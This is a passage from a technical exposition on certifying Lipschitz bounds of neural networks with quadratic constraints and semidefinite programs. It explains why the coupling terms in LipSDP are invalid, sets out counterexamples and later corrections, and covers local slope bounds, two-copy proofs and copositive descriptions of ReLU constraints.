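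The two linear inequalities, $z\ge0$ and $z\ge v$, are the least likely to mislead. A quadratic form in $(v,z,1)$ can express them only by multiplying them by the constant 1, and subtracting one run from another turns that 1 into 0. The inequalities then reduce to $0\ge0$, which is true but useless. The other four statements don't contain the constant, so subtraction keeps the same matrix but makes the constraint false.

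For a pair of inputs, the equality becomes an inequality. The term $\Delta z(\Delta v-\Delta z)$ can be positive but never negative, because the slopes lie in [0, 1]. At a single input the term is zero, so its multiplier in a proof can be positive or negative. Vahedi Noori and colleagues therefore allow any diagonal matrix of multipliers for single inputs, but only nonnegative ones for pairs.

To see what a negative weight can do, take $f(x)=\varphi(x)-x/2$, which equals $|x|/2$. With $z=\varphi(x)$,

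$$f(x)^2-\tfrac14x^2=-z(x-z).$$

The right-hand side is zero, so $|f(x)|=|x|/2$ for every $x$. The S-procedure needs a weight of −1 on $z(x-z)$ to prove the lower half of this statement, $|f(x)|\ge|x|/2$. For differences, the identity becomes

$$(\Delta f)^2-\tfrac14(\Delta x)^2=-\Delta z(\Delta x-\Delta z).$$

Now the right-hand side is at most zero, which correctly gives a Lipschitz bound of ½. Using the weight −1 here would also imply that $|\Delta f|\ge\tfrac12|\Delta x|$, which is false because $f(1)=f(-1)=\tfrac12$.

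In LipSDP with slope limits 0 and 1, allowing negative weights on single neurons would do no harm, because the matrix inequality already rules them out. The inequality requires a negative semidefinite matrix, which has no positive diagonal entries. The diagonal entry for a neuron with weight $t$ is $-2t$ plus a nonnegative number, so $t$ must be at least 0. The inequality does not guarantee nonnegative weights for constraints that link different neurons.

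### Linking two neurons in the same run

The neurons of a network usually share one activation function. The points $(v_i,z_i)$ and $(v_j,z_j)$ of any two neurons then lie on the same graph, even if the neurons are in different layers. If the slopes of φ lie in [0, 1], so does the slope of the chord between these points:

$$(z_i-z_j)\bigl((v_i-v_j)-(z_i-z_j)\bigr)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

This constraint applies to a single run, because the differences in it are between two neurons at the same network input $x$. It is a coupling constraint with weight matrix $(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top$, where $e_i$ is the vector with a 1 in position $i$ and zeros elsewhere. For two neurons, this matrix has ones on the diagonal and minus ones off it.

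In the two-neuron network, the neurons receive $-x-1$ and $-x+1$, so $v_2-v_1=2$ for every $x$. Write $d=z_2-z_1$. The coupling constraint says that $d(2-d)\ge0$, so $d$ lies between 0 and 2. Since $f(x)=d-0.5$, the output lies in [−0.5, 1.5] for every $x$. The S-procedure finds both limits with a weight of ½:

$$\tfrac12d(2-d)+(d-2)=-\tfrac12(d-2)^2,\qquad \tfrac12d(2-d)-d=-\tfrac12d^2 .$$

The lower limit cannot be improved, because $f(x)$ approaches −0.5 for large positive and negative $x$. Without coupling, the sector bound [0, 1] and $|z|\le1$ are not enough to prove any lower limit above −1.5, because the cut-off function, which equals $v$ for $|v|\le1$ and 0 otherwise, satisfies both. If it replaces tanh, the neurons receive 1 and 3 at $x=-2$ and output 1 and 0, so the network outputs −1.5.

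The cut-off function violates the coupling constraint, since $d=-1$ gives $d(2-d)=-3$. The coupling constraint therefore requires a slope restriction on φ, even though it involves only one network input.

Coupling can also make a large difference in feedback systems. Boczar, Lessard and colleagues (2017), in *Exponential Stability Analysis via Integral Quadratic Constraints*, connected a linear system to two copies of the same nonlinearity. Both copies receive the same signal, and they act on the state with opposite signs, so they cancel. The state then decays at a rate of 0.5 per step. Constraints on each copy alone could certify a rate of only about 0.825, because they allow the two copies to be different functions. Constraints for a repeated nonlinearity certified 0.5. (Both sets of constraints also linked different time steps.)

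Boczar and colleagues state their theorem for a function "in the [α, β] sector", but α and β have to bound the function's slopes. The quantiser from earlier never decreases and lies in the sector [0, 1]. With a step of 1, two neurons that receive 1 and 0.999 output 1 and 0. The coupling constraint then fails because its left-hand side is $1\cdot(0.001-1)=-0.999$.

### Doubly hyperdominant matrices

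A weighted sum of coupling constraints is again a valid constraint. Adding the sector bound of each neuron, which requires $\varphi(0)=0$, gives the weight matrices

$$T=\sum_i\lambda_{ii}\,e_ie_i^\top+\sum_{i<j}\lambda_{ij}\,(e_i-e_j)(e_i-e_j)^\top,\qquad \lambda_{ij}\ge0 .$$

The entry of $T$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is $-\lambda_{ij}$, and row $i$ adds up to $\lambda_{ii}$. These matrices are therefore exactly the symmetric matrices with no positive entries off the diagonal and no negative row sums. A matrix $Q$ is doubly hyperdominant if it has no positive entries off the diagonal and none of its row sums or column sums is negative. It need not be symmetric. Vahedi Noori and colleagues use the fact that

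$$z^\top Q\,(v-z)\ \ge\ 0$$

for every doubly hyperdominant $Q$ if φ has slopes in [0, 1] and $\varphi(0)=0$.

The reason is that $\varphi(v)$ and $v-\varphi(v)$ are both nondecreasing in $v$, so sorting the neurons by input also sorts the outputs $z_i$ and the remainders $v_i-z_i$. By the rearrangement inequality, the sum of the entrywise products of two lists is largest when both lists are in the same order. For three tanh neurons with inputs 0, 1 and 2, the sum of the products $z_i(v_i-z_i)$ is 1.18. Multiplying each output by the next neuron's remainder instead, and the last output by the first remainder, gives a sum of 0.79. The gap of 0.39 is the value of $z^\top Q(v-z)$ for a nonsymmetric $Q$ with ones on the diagonal and a single −1 in each row.

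For ReLU, these constraints combine with the identities from the table. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) collects into one matrix the constraints that Fazlyab and colleagues had used in their safety paper. Multiplied out, it reads

$$2\nu^\top(z-v)+2\eta^\top z+2z^\top(\Lambda+T)(v-z)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The vectors ν and η have nonnegative entries, Λ is a diagonal matrix whose entries may have either sign, and $T$ is a sum of coupling terms with nonnegative weights. Every part is valid for a single run. For differences between two runs, the constant 1 cancels, so the first two terms vanish. Λ must also be nonnegative, and $T$ must be dropped.

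### The false lemma in LipSDP

Lemma 1 of the LipSDP paper keeps $T$. Fazlyab and colleagues state there that

$$2\,(\Delta z-\alpha\,\Delta v)^{\top}\,T\,(\beta\,\Delta v-\Delta z)\ \ge\ 0$$

for any two input vectors and every $T$ of the form above, including the coupling terms. Their two main theorems then let the solver search over all these matrices for the smallest Lipschitz bound.

Pauli and colleagues constructed the two-neuron network to disprove this. Choose $T=(e_1-e_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top$. Both entries of $W^0$ are −1, so $TW^0=0$. The output weights are $W^1=[-1\ \ 1]$, so $W^{1\top}W^1$ is the same matrix as $T$. With slope limits 0 and 1, the LipSDP matrix becomes

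$$M=\begin{bmatrix}-L^2&0\\0&-2T+T\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}-L^2&0&0\\0&-1&1\\0&1&-1\end{bmatrix},$$

with eigenvalues $-L^2$, 0 and −2. It is negative semidefinite for every $L$, so the theorem would make any positive number, however small, a Lipschitz bound. The true constant is about 0.933. Two evaluations are enough to expose the error, since the inputs 0 and 1 have outputs 1.023 and 0.464 and rule out every bound below 0.559.

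Both neurons' inputs change by the same amount, $-\Delta x$, so $\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2=0$ and the lemma's inequality reduces to

$$-2(\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)^2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

This can hold only if the two outputs always change by the same amount, which would make $f$ constant. But for the inputs 1 and 0, the neurons' outputs change by −0.202 and −0.762, and the left-hand side is −0.625.

The conclusion would be right if the two neurons had equal biases, because they would then always have the same output and $f$ would be the constant −0.5. But LipSDP doesn't use the biases, so its certificate must also hold for the actual biases, −1 and 1.

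If the network has no biases and $\varphi(0)=0$, the same matrix certifies a gain bound when the vector contains values instead of differences, because the coupling terms hold within a single run. The two-neuron network always outputs 0 without its biases, so every $L$ is a correct gain bound for it. The coupled version of LipSDP is therefore a correct method for gain bounds but not for Lipschitz bounds.

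### Four points and two chords

Within one run, two neurons give two points on the graph of φ, and the slope restriction applies to the chord between them. Two runs give four points. Neuron 1 has a chord between its own two points, with slope $s_1$, and neuron 2 has another, with slope $s_2$. The difference of the differences is

$$\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2=s_1\,\Delta v_1-s_2\,\Delta v_2 .$$

Lemma 1 requires $\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2$ to lie between 0 and $\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2$ when the slope limits are 0 and 1. This holds if $s_1=s_2$, but the two chords can lie on different parts of the graph and have unrelated slopes. With $\Delta v_1=1.1$, $\Delta v_2=1$, $s_1=1$ and $s_2=0$, the ratio of $\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2$ to $\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2$ is 11, and exchanging the slopes changes it to −10.

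The proof in the appendix to the LipSDP paper misapplies its Lemma 2. In that lemma, Fazlyab and colleagues correctly prove the constraint for values when a vector function applies the same scalar function to every coordinate. To extend the constraint to differences, they apply the lemma to the neurons' shifted functions $\psi_r(u)=\varphi(r+u)-\varphi(r)$, which are zero at $u=0$ and have the same slope limits as φ. But each neuron has its own reference input $r$, so the neurons no longer share a function. In the two-neuron network with reference $x=0$, one neuron has the shifted function $\psi_{-1}$ and the other has $\psi_1$. The terms with $\lambda_{ii}$ remain valid because each involves only one neuron.

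Pauli and colleagues also refute Lemma 1 directly, with two ReLU neurons and no network around them. The input vectors are $x=(0,1)$ and $y=(-1.5,0)$, which ReLU maps to $(0,1)$ and $(0,0)$. So

$$\Delta v=(1.5,\,1),\qquad \Delta z=(0,\,1),\qquad \Delta v_1-\Delta v_2=0.5,\qquad \Delta z_1-\Delta z_2=-1 .$$

For the same coupling matrix $T$, the quadratic form equals

$$2\cdot(-1)\cdot\bigl(0.5-(-1)\bigr)=-3 .$$

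Pauli and colleagues print −2, which would be the value for $y=(-1,0)$. Either number disproves the lemma, which requires the form to be nonnegative.

This example also shows how the sorting argument fails for differences. The changes in output are $(0,1)$, and the remainders $\Delta v-\Delta z$ are $(1.5,0)$. One list increases while the other decreases, which cannot happen within a single run.

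Constraints that link neurons can be valid for differences if they allow for unrelated chords. Vahedi Noori and colleagues proved one for ReLU:

$$(\Delta v_1-\Delta v_2)^2+2\,\Delta z_1\,\Delta z_2\ \ge\ 0 .$$

The proof uses only the fact that each $\Delta z_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta v_i$, so the two neurons can have different activation functions.

### What survives from 2019

The LipSDP paper describes three variants. LipSDP-Network couples all pairs of hidden neurons across all layers, so its number of weights grows with the square of the number of neurons. LipSDP-Neuron has one weight per neuron, and LipSDP-Layer has one per layer. Both use only diagonal matrices, so the counterexamples don't affect them.

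Giving up the coupling terms never leaves the program without a solution. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) argues this for one hidden layer, using the diagonal matrix $T=\tfrac12\lVert W^1\rVert^2I$. That choice is slightly too small. For a single neuron with both weights equal to 1 and slope limits 0 and 1, it gives

$$M=\begin{bmatrix}-L^2&\tfrac12\\[2pt]\tfrac12&0\end{bmatrix},$$

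which has a positive eigenvalue for every $L$. Twice that $T$ is always large enough, because the lower right block is then strictly negative definite and a sufficiently large $L$ takes care of the rest.

Most of the 2019 experiments remain valid because they used LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer. These include the comparison with earlier methods on classifiers of handwritten digits and the reported running times, including those for the network with 50,000 neurons. The results for LipSDP-Network do not hold. In one experiment, Fazlyab and colleagues coupled a growing number of random pairs of neurons in a hidden layer of 100 and plotted the resulting bounds. The computation times in that plot are still informative, but the bounds are not certified.

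They also wrote that the version with all the weights gave bounds that "almost coincide with the naive lower bound", meaning the norm of the product of all the weight matrices. Invalid constraints can produce the same agreement, so this doesn't show that the bounds are accurate. With slope limits 0 and 1, LipSDP can never return less than this norm. Coupling terms don't change that, because they vanish when Δz equals Δv. Extra constraints, whether valid or not, can only lower the result towards the norm. For the two-neuron network, $W^1W^0=0$ and the coupled program returns 0.

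LipSDP-Network sometimes returns a valid bound. For the ReLU network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1, the floor is 2 and the diagonal program reaches it, so the coupled program must also return 2. In general, the coupled result can lie on either side of the true constant, and the solver's output isn't enough to tell which. An underestimate is the harmful error, because the distance within which a classifier's label is guaranteed is inversely proportional to $L$, and wrongly halving $L$ would double that distance.

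### Corrections and later use

Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) use the coupling terms again in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, which shares three authors with LipSDP. They split the large LipSDP matrix inequality into smaller ones with the same optimum. They number the neurons consecutively through the layers and couple those whose numbers differ by at most τ. On random networks with up to 50 layers, they report that the estimate improves by at least an order of magnitude as τ increases. The first version, from April 2022, presents increasing τ as a way to get tighter bounds with little extra computation and gives no caveat.

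In a footnote to the revised version, Xue and colleagues acknowledge the counterexample by Pauli and colleagues and write that, in general, "only the (τ=0) case will certify the Lipschitz constant". The weights are diagonal at τ = 0, so the decomposition and its speed advantage on deep networks remain valid, but the order-of-magnitude improvement depends on the false lemma. Xue and colleagues still claim tighter estimates in the revised abstract and conclusion.

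The footnote also describes the original LipSDP claim as "since amended", but the NeurIPS proceedings version by Fazlyab and colleagues and a preprint version both still state Lemma 1 and the first theorem with the full set of coupling matrices. Anyone who implements the method from these texts, or from the 2026 survey *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, will reproduce the error.

Other papers have made the correction. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) says that Fazlyab and colleagues "wrongly proposed full matrices" and uses diagonal ones instead. Abdeen and colleagues explain in a remark on their version of the theorem that a diagonal $T$ avoids the counterexamples. The 2023 paper on certified robustness, which Fazlyab co-wrote, states the constraint for diagonal matrices only and doesn't discuss the earlier lemma.

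### The warning in recurrent equilibrium networks

The same restriction applies to networks with memory. In *Recurrent Equilibrium Networks*, Revay, Wang and Manchester (2021) designed recurrent models that are contracting, meaning any two starting states converge exponentially under the same input sequence. They note that richer multipliers for repeated nonlinearities can be used if the goal is only to show that signals stay bounded. These multipliers are not valid for contraction, because the change in a neuron's output depends on the input at which the change starts, and that input can differ between neurons. Revay and colleagues therefore use one positive weight per neuron.

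At each time step, their model solves an implicit equation $z=\Phi(Dz+b)$, where $D$ feeds the neurons' outputs back into their inputs. For slopes in [0, 1], a unique solution exists for every $b$ if some diagonal matrix Λ with positive entries satisfies

$$2\Lambda-\Lambda D-D^\top\Lambda\ \succ\ 0 ,$$

meaning that the matrix on the left is positive definite. Uniqueness is a pair property, and a small example shows what would happen if coupling terms were allowed here. Take

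$$D=\begin{bmatrix}2&-2\\2&-2\end{bmatrix},\qquad T=I+2(e_1-e_2)(e_1-e_2)^\top=\begin{bmatrix}3&-2\\-2&3\end{bmatrix}.$$

With $T$ in place of Λ, the condition holds:

$$2T-TD-D^\top T=\begin{bmatrix}2&-4\\-4&10\end{bmatrix}\succ0 .$$

But with ReLU and $b=(-1,-10)$, the equation has at least two solutions, $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$. In the second, the neurons receive 1 and −8 and output 1 and 0. No diagonal Λ passes the test, because the first diagonal entry of the condition is $2\lambda_1-4\lambda_1$, which is negative.

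When $b=0$, $z=0$ is a solution, and the coupled matrix does prove that it is the only one. Any solution $z$ involves only one input, $v=Dz$, so the coupling constraint applies and gives $z^\top T(Dz-z)\ge0$. Positive definiteness makes the same expression negative unless $z=0$.

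## Using facts about single inputs to tighten Lipschitz bounds

A fact about single inputs generally becomes false when its values are replaced by differences, but it can still help prove a Lipschitz bound. One method uses such facts to bound the range of inputs each neuron can receive, then bounds the activation function's slope over that range only. Another writes the proof for two complete copies of the network, keeping the values in each copy so that the facts still apply.

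### Slope limits on a region

Suppose only inputs with $|x|\le0.2$ matter for the two-neuron network. Its neurons receive $-x-1$ and $-x+1$, so their inputs stay in [−1.2, −0.8] and [0.8, 1.2]. On both intervals the derivative of tanh ranges from 0.305 to 0.559, so the slope of any chord within either interval also lies between these values.

Both neurons' inputs change by the same amount, $\Delta v=-\Delta x$. For slope limits α and β, the Lipschitz program with $T=I$ and $L=\beta-\alpha$ then gives

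$$2\sum_{i=1}^{2}(\Delta z_i-\alpha\Delta v)(\beta\Delta v-\Delta z_i)+(\Delta f)^2-(\beta-\alpha)^2(\Delta x)^2=-\bigl(\Delta z_1+\Delta z_2-(\alpha+\beta)\Delta v\bigr)^2 .$$

So $L=0.559-0.305=0.254$, which is the true constant on this region. The limits 0 and 1, which hold everywhere, give only $L=1$. The improvement comes from the biases, which determine where on the graph each neuron operates.

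Hashemi and colleagues developed this method for whole networks. For a smooth activation function, they use the smallest and largest derivatives on each neuron's interval as that neuron's slope limits. For ReLU, both limits are 1 if the neuron's input is never negative and 0 if its input is always negative. Otherwise, the limits remain 0 and 1, however narrow the interval is.

If both limits are 1, the neuron's term in the proof is $-2\lambda(\Delta z-\Delta v)^2$. This is zero for every actual pair of inputs, so Hashemi and colleagues allow the weight λ to have either sign. This freedom doesn't help, because a negative λ can only make the required inequality harder to satisfy. Increasing λ always helps, and as λ goes to infinity, the effect approaches that of replacing the neuron by the identity. Khalife and colleagues make that replacement directly when they compute reachable sets, and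 also delete neurons that are always off. Both steps make the semidefinite program smaller.

Hashemi and colleagues find the intervals by starting from a box of inputs and using interval arithmetic to compute the exact range of each neuron in the first layer. They then enclose the activation function between two straight lines on each interval and use these to bound the inputs to the next layer. The resulting intervals are usually wider than the true ranges, which loosens the Lipschitz bound but keeps it valid.

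Xu and Sivaranjani proved that narrower slope limits never lead to a larger bound. When the interval shrinks from [0, 1] to [a, 1], an identity is enough:

$$\Delta z(\Delta v-\Delta z)=\frac{1}{1-a}(\Delta z-a\Delta v)(\Delta v-\Delta z)+\frac{a}{1-a}(\Delta v-\Delta z)^2 .$$

The last term is never negative, so dividing the neuron's weight by $1-a$ turns any certificate for [0, 1] into a certificate for [a, 1] with the same $L$.

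Xu and Sivaranjani obtain the intervals from Lipschitz bounds. They run the network on the centre of the region and bound how fast each neuron's input can change. Multiplying that bound by the radius of the region gives an interval around the value of that input at the centre. The interval narrows the neuron's slope limits, which tightens the bounds for the next layer. In their experiments, the final bound approaches the norm of the network's derivative at the centre as the region shrinks.

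However, their printed formula for the upper slope limit of tanh on [a, b], $1-\tanh^2(\min\{|a|,|b|\})$, is wrong. On [−1, 1] it gives 0.42, the same as the lower limit, so tanh would have to be linear there. Their general rule, which takes the largest derivative on the interval, correctly gives 1.

### What the local bounds achieve

Hashemi and colleagues tested their method on random tanh networks of several sizes, with ten networks of each size. They let every input coordinate vary between −ε and ε and divided the local bound by the global one. The ratio approached 1 as ε grew, because the neurons' intervals eventually covered almost the whole range of slopes.

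They also trained a ReLU classifier of handwritten digits with 784 inputs and hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 neurons. For one test image, the score vector had to move by at least 11.14 before the label could change. If no pixel changes by more than ε, the image moves by at most 28ε, since 28 is the square root of 784. The label therefore cannot change as long as $28\varepsilon L<11.14$, where $L$ is the local Lipschitz bound. Because $L$ depends on ε, they searched for the value at which the two sides are equal and found ε = 0.0589, with $L=6.75$. The global bound of 14.38 guarantees the label only up to ε = 0.0277, so for this one image the local method roughly doubled the guaranteed distance.

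On a random ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 neurons, the local bound was tighter than the bounds from two linear-programming-style methods, FastLip and LipLP. The mixed-integer program LipMIP computes the exact Lipschitz constant, but it becomes too slow on larger networks.

Intervals lose accuracy because they describe each neuron separately. For $|x|\le2$, the neurons of the two-neuron network have the input intervals [−3, 1] and [−1, 3], and tanh has slopes from 0.01 to 1 on both. These ranges give a Lipschitz bound of 0.99, but the true constant is 0.933. The bound covers the case where one neuron has its steepest slope while the other has its flattest, which can't happen because their inputs always differ by 2.

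Splitting the region into pieces and bounding each one recovers most of the lost tightness. The output change along a straight line between two inputs is the sum of the changes within the pieces it crosses, so the largest of the pieces' bounds is valid for the whole region. With pieces of length 0.1, the bound falls to 0.942. For the ReLU network $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, two pieces give the exact bound of 1, whereas the global Lipschitz program returns 2. Two are enough because only the first neuron is active when $x>0$ and only the second when $x<0$. However, the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the input dimension.

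### A local sector is not a local slope interval

On [−1, 1], the ratio $\tanh(v)/v$ lies between $\tanh(1)\approx0.762$ and 1, so tanh lies in the sector [0.762, 1]. Its slope on the same interval ranges over [0.420, 1]. The sector is less than half as wide as the slope interval, so someone who wants a tight Lipschitz bound may be tempted to use it.

The network

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+0.5)-\tanh(x-0.5),\qquad |x|\le0.5,$$

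shows what goes wrong. Both neurons receive inputs in [−1, 1], and the identity above again gives the bound β − α. With the sector limits in place of the slope limits, this is 0.24. But the inputs 0.4 and 0.5 have outputs 0.816 and 0.762, so the output changes by 0.54 times the change in input. The correct slope limits give 0.58. This is the true constant, since at $x=0.5$ one neuron has slope 0.42 and the other has slope 1.

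The sector is the right constraint for bounding the output. With ratios $r_1$ and $r_2$ between 0.762 and 1,

$$f(x)=r_1(0.5+x)+r_2(0.5-x).$$

The two factors in brackets are nonnegative and add up to 1, so $f(x)$ is a weighted average of $r_1$ and $r_2$ and lies in [0.762, 1]. The true range is [0.762, 0.924], so the lower limit is exact.

Using slopes where a sector would do is valid but wasteful. Hashemi and colleagues used slopes this way in a control example. They trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons on 6,284 states to imitate a controller that solves an optimisation problem at every step. They then looked for an ellipse around the equilibrium that the system never leaves once inside. Their method worked in a box where both state variables lie between −0.669 and 0.669.

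The equilibrium in that example is known to be zero, so only one of the two compared states can vary, and offset sectors would have been enough. If a ReLU neuron's input is 1 at the equilibrium and ranges from −1 to 2 over the box, chords from (1, 1) have slopes between ½ and 1, whereas chords between arbitrary pairs of points have slopes between 0 and 1. Using the narrower interval might have allowed a larger box.

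### Two copies of the network

Because a property of pairs is a single-input property of two copies of the network, we can also keep both runs in the proof. The vector then becomes $(x,x',z,z',1)$ instead of (Δx, Δz), and the goal is still

$$\lVert f(x)-f(x')\rVert^2-L^2\lVert x-x'\rVert^2\ \le\ 0 .$$

The differences now appear only in the goal. The constraints describe values, and the constant 1 is available again, so the proof can use biases, input sets and bounds such as $|z|\le1$.

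With $n$ neurons per copy, the two runs produce $2n$ points on the graph of φ. If φ has slopes in [0, 1], the chord between any two of these points does too. For any two of the $2n$ inputs, $a$ and $b$,

$$\bigl(\varphi(a)-\varphi(b)\bigr)\Bigl((a-b)-\bigl(\varphi(a)-\varphi(b)\bigr)\Bigr)\ \ge\ 0 .$$

Li and colleagues apply this constraint to neuron inputs within one run and across two runs. If $a$ and $b$ are the inputs to one neuron in the two runs, it is the slope restriction from the Lipschitz program. If they are the inputs to two neurons in one run, it is the coupling constraint. It also holds between one neuron in the first run and another in the second, a comparison that the Lipschitz program cannot express. The false lemma behind LipSDP-Network subtracted one neuron's change between the runs from another's, and this difference doesn't correspond to any chord of the activation function.

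For ReLU there are more constraints. Since $z$ and $z-v$ are nonnegative for every neuron in every run, products of these quantities from different runs are nonnegative as well. The slope restriction is the sum of two such products:

$$\Delta z(\Delta v-\Delta z)=z\,(z'-v')+z'\,(z-v).$$

The proof uses the identity $z(z-v)=0$ for both runs. Two-copy programs can weight the two products differently, whereas the Lipschitz program has to use a single weight for both.

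For $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, these facts close the gap between 2 and 1 without splitting the region. The neurons receive $x$ and $-x$, and every choice of numbers satisfies

$$(z_1-z_2-x)^2=z_1(z_1-x)+z_2(z_2+x)-z_1z_2-(z_1-x)(z_2+x).$$

For ReLU outputs, the first two terms on the right are zero and the other two are at most zero. The square must therefore vanish, which proves $f(x)=x$. Let $e=f(x)-x$ and $e'=f(x')-x'$ be the errors in the two runs. For every η > 0,

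$$(\Delta f)^2=(\Delta x+e-e')^2\le(1+\eta)(\Delta x)^2+2\Bigl(1+\frac1\eta\Bigr)(e^2+e'^2).$$

Applying the identity in each run removes $e^2$ and $e'^2$, so the S-procedure can certify any $L$ above 1. The coupling terms don't prevent this, because each one involves only a single run.

### Comparing two different systems

Li and colleagues developed their program to compare two different networks, such as a network and a version with rounded or deleted weights. They bound the difference between the outputs by

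$$\lVert f_1(x_1)-f_2(x_2)\rVert^2\le\gamma+\gamma_1\lVert x_1\rVert^2+\gamma_2\lVert x_2\rVert^2+\gamma_x\lVert x_1-x_2\rVert^2 .$$

If the two networks are identical and the first three coefficients are zero, $\sqrt{\gamma_x}$ is a Lipschitz bound on the input region. Li and colleagues mention the case of identical networks, but their experiments compare pairs of different random ReLU networks with one input and up to four hidden layers of ten neurons. The bounds held in every test but became looser as the number of neurons increased.

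The second system can also be a controller. *Bounding the difference between model predictive control and neural networks* (Drummond, Duncan and colleagues, 2022) compares a network with the model predictive controller it imitates, which chooses its action by minimising a predicted cost subject to limits $Lu\le b$, where $L$ is here a matrix. The slack $b-Lu$ is nonnegative, as are a ReLU neuron's output $z$ and its excess $z-v$. Multiplying the slack by either $z$ or $z-v$ therefore gives a nonnegative product, which is a constraint linking the two controllers. Such products would not give valid constraints on differences between two runs, because those differences have no fixed sign.

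Both controllers receive the same state $x$, so a bound on the difference between their actions is a single-input property, even though the proof involves two systems. Drummond and colleagues trained ten networks of each of five sizes, from 3 to 100 neurons, and obtained bounds proportional to $\lVert x\rVert^2$, with no constant term. The bounds were fairly tight for the small networks and looser for the large ones.

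### Every quadratic constraint that ReLU satisfies

Vahedi Noori and colleagues described all quadratic constraints on ReLU that omit the constant 1, first for one input and then for pairs. Their result partly answers how much more a better choice of constraints could achieve.

Their description uses copositive matrices. A symmetric matrix $F$ is copositive if $u^\top Fu\ge0$ for every vector $u$ with no negative entries. Every positive semidefinite matrix is copositive, but so is

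$$\begin{bmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{bmatrix},$$

whose quadratic form $2u_1u_2$ is negative for some vectors with entries of opposite signs.

Take a layer of $n$ ReLUs and fix the sign of each input. Let $D$ be the diagonal matrix of these signs, so that $v=Du$ with $u\ge0$. ReLU keeps the positive inputs and sets the others to zero, which means $\Phi(v)=\tfrac12(I+D)u$. Substituting both expressions into the quadratic form gives

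$$\begin{bmatrix}v\\ \Phi(v)\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}M\begin{bmatrix}v\\ \Phi(v)\end{bmatrix}=u^\top M_Du,\qquad M_D=\begin{bmatrix}D\\ \tfrac12(I+D)\end{bmatrix}^{\!\top}M\begin{bmatrix}D\\ \tfrac12(I+D)\end{bmatrix}.$$

The constraint holds for all inputs with these signs exactly when $M_D$ is copositive. There are $2^n$ sign patterns, and $M$ is a valid constraint if and only if $M_D$ is copositive for every one of them.

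Vahedi Noori and colleagues tested the complete set on a feedback system with four ReLUs, gradually increasing the strength of the feedback. They could prove stability up to a strength of about 1.10 with the complete set, compared with 0.699 with the previously known constraints. Computing 20 bounds on the system's gain took 22.1 seconds with the complete set and 17.5 seconds with the earlier constraints.

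For pairs of inputs, they reduce the problem to one input of a layer twice as large. The vector of differences is a linear function of the values in both runs:

$$\begin{bmatrix}v-v'\\ z-z'\end{bmatrix}=R\begin{bmatrix}v\\ v'\\ z\\ z'\end{bmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{bmatrix}I&-I&0&0\\0&0&I&-I\end{bmatrix}.$$

The quadratic form of $M$ at the differences therefore equals the quadratic form of $R^\top MR$ at the values. Since $v$ and $v'$ are arbitrary, together they can be any input to $2n$ ReLUs. So $M$ is an incremental constraint for $n$ ReLUs exactly when $R^\top MR$ is an ordinary constraint for $2n$ ReLUs. Applying the test for one input to $R^\top MR$ gives $2^{2n}=4^n$ copositivity conditions.

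For a single neuron and the matrix for slopes in [0, 1], the pair $v=p\ge0$ and $v'=-q\le0$ gives $\Delta v=p+q$ and $\Delta z=p$, so the form equals $2pq$. This confirms that the multiplier must be nonnegative for pairs, although it can have either sign for a single input.

### Incremental constraints contain only slopes

The differences that $n$ ReLUs can produce are exactly those that the $n$ slope restrictions allow, because each neuron's Δz can be any number between 0 and Δv, independently of the other neurons. For example, the inputs $s$ and $s-1$ give $\Delta v=1$ and $\Delta z=s$ for any $s$ in [0, 1].

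The complete incremental set therefore contains no information about ReLU beyond its slope limits. All its constraints also hold for tanh, and for a layer whose neurons have different activation functions with slopes in [0, 1]. For $\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)$, these constraints are still not enough to prove a bound below 2, because they allow both neurons to pass on the full change. The two-copy proof succeeds because it also uses the neurons' values at each input.

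Most of the $4^n$ conditions are redundant for the same reason. Once we fix the signs of $\Delta v$, we can write $\Delta v=D(p+q)$ and $\Delta z=Dp$ with nonnegative vectors $p$ and $q$, so $2^n$ conditions cover every possible difference. Exchanging the two runs reverses all signs without changing the quadratic form, so $2^{n-1}$ conditions are enough, which for three neurons means 4 instead of 64.

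What the additional constraints can do is help the S-procedure, which often fails to prove things that follow from the slope restrictions. Vahedi Noori and colleagues demonstrate this on a ReLU network with three inputs, hidden layers of two neurons and one neuron, and two outputs. Apart from the biases, which don't affect the bounds, the three neurons receive

$$v_1=-0.575x_1+0.42x_2+0.05x_3,\qquad v_2=-0.73x_1+0.2x_2-1.02x_3,\qquad v_3=1.12z_1-0.63z_2,$$

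and the two outputs are $-0.7z_3$ and $-1.3z_3$.

| Constraints on differences | Lipschitz bound | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Slope restriction for each neuron | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Slope restrictions and the new family linking neurons | 1.2528 | 0.3 s |
| Complete incremental set (relaxed) | 1.1817 | 3.6 s |

They also drew 10 million random pairs of inputs. The largest ratio of output change to input change was 1.1817, which matches to all reported digits the bound from the complete set.

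For a network this small, we can confirm the result without sampling. As long as no neuron switches on or off, the network is affine, and its Lipschitz constant is the norm of the product of its weight matrices after removing the neurons that are off. If the last neuron is on, this norm is 1.1804 with only the first neuron of the first layer on, 1.1815 with only the second on, and 1.1817 with both. Whatever the biases are, some inputs turn all three neurons on, so the exact constant is 1.1817.

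The norm is a convex function of each neuron's slope, so over slopes from 0 to 1 it reaches its maximum when each slope is 0 or 1. The slope restrictions therefore imply a bound of 1.1817, and the 6% excess in the first row of the table comes entirely from the S-procedure.

### The new family and its slack

The new family in the second row of the table consists of weighted sums of the constraint $(\Delta v_i-\Delta v_j)^2+2\,\Delta z_i\,\Delta z_j\ge0$ from the previous section. Vahedi Noori and colleagues found it while studying examples in which the slope restrictions alone gave loose bounds. The family adds almost no computing time, but it didn't improve the bound here.

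The constraint is weaker than it needs to be. For any nonnegative $a$ and $b$,

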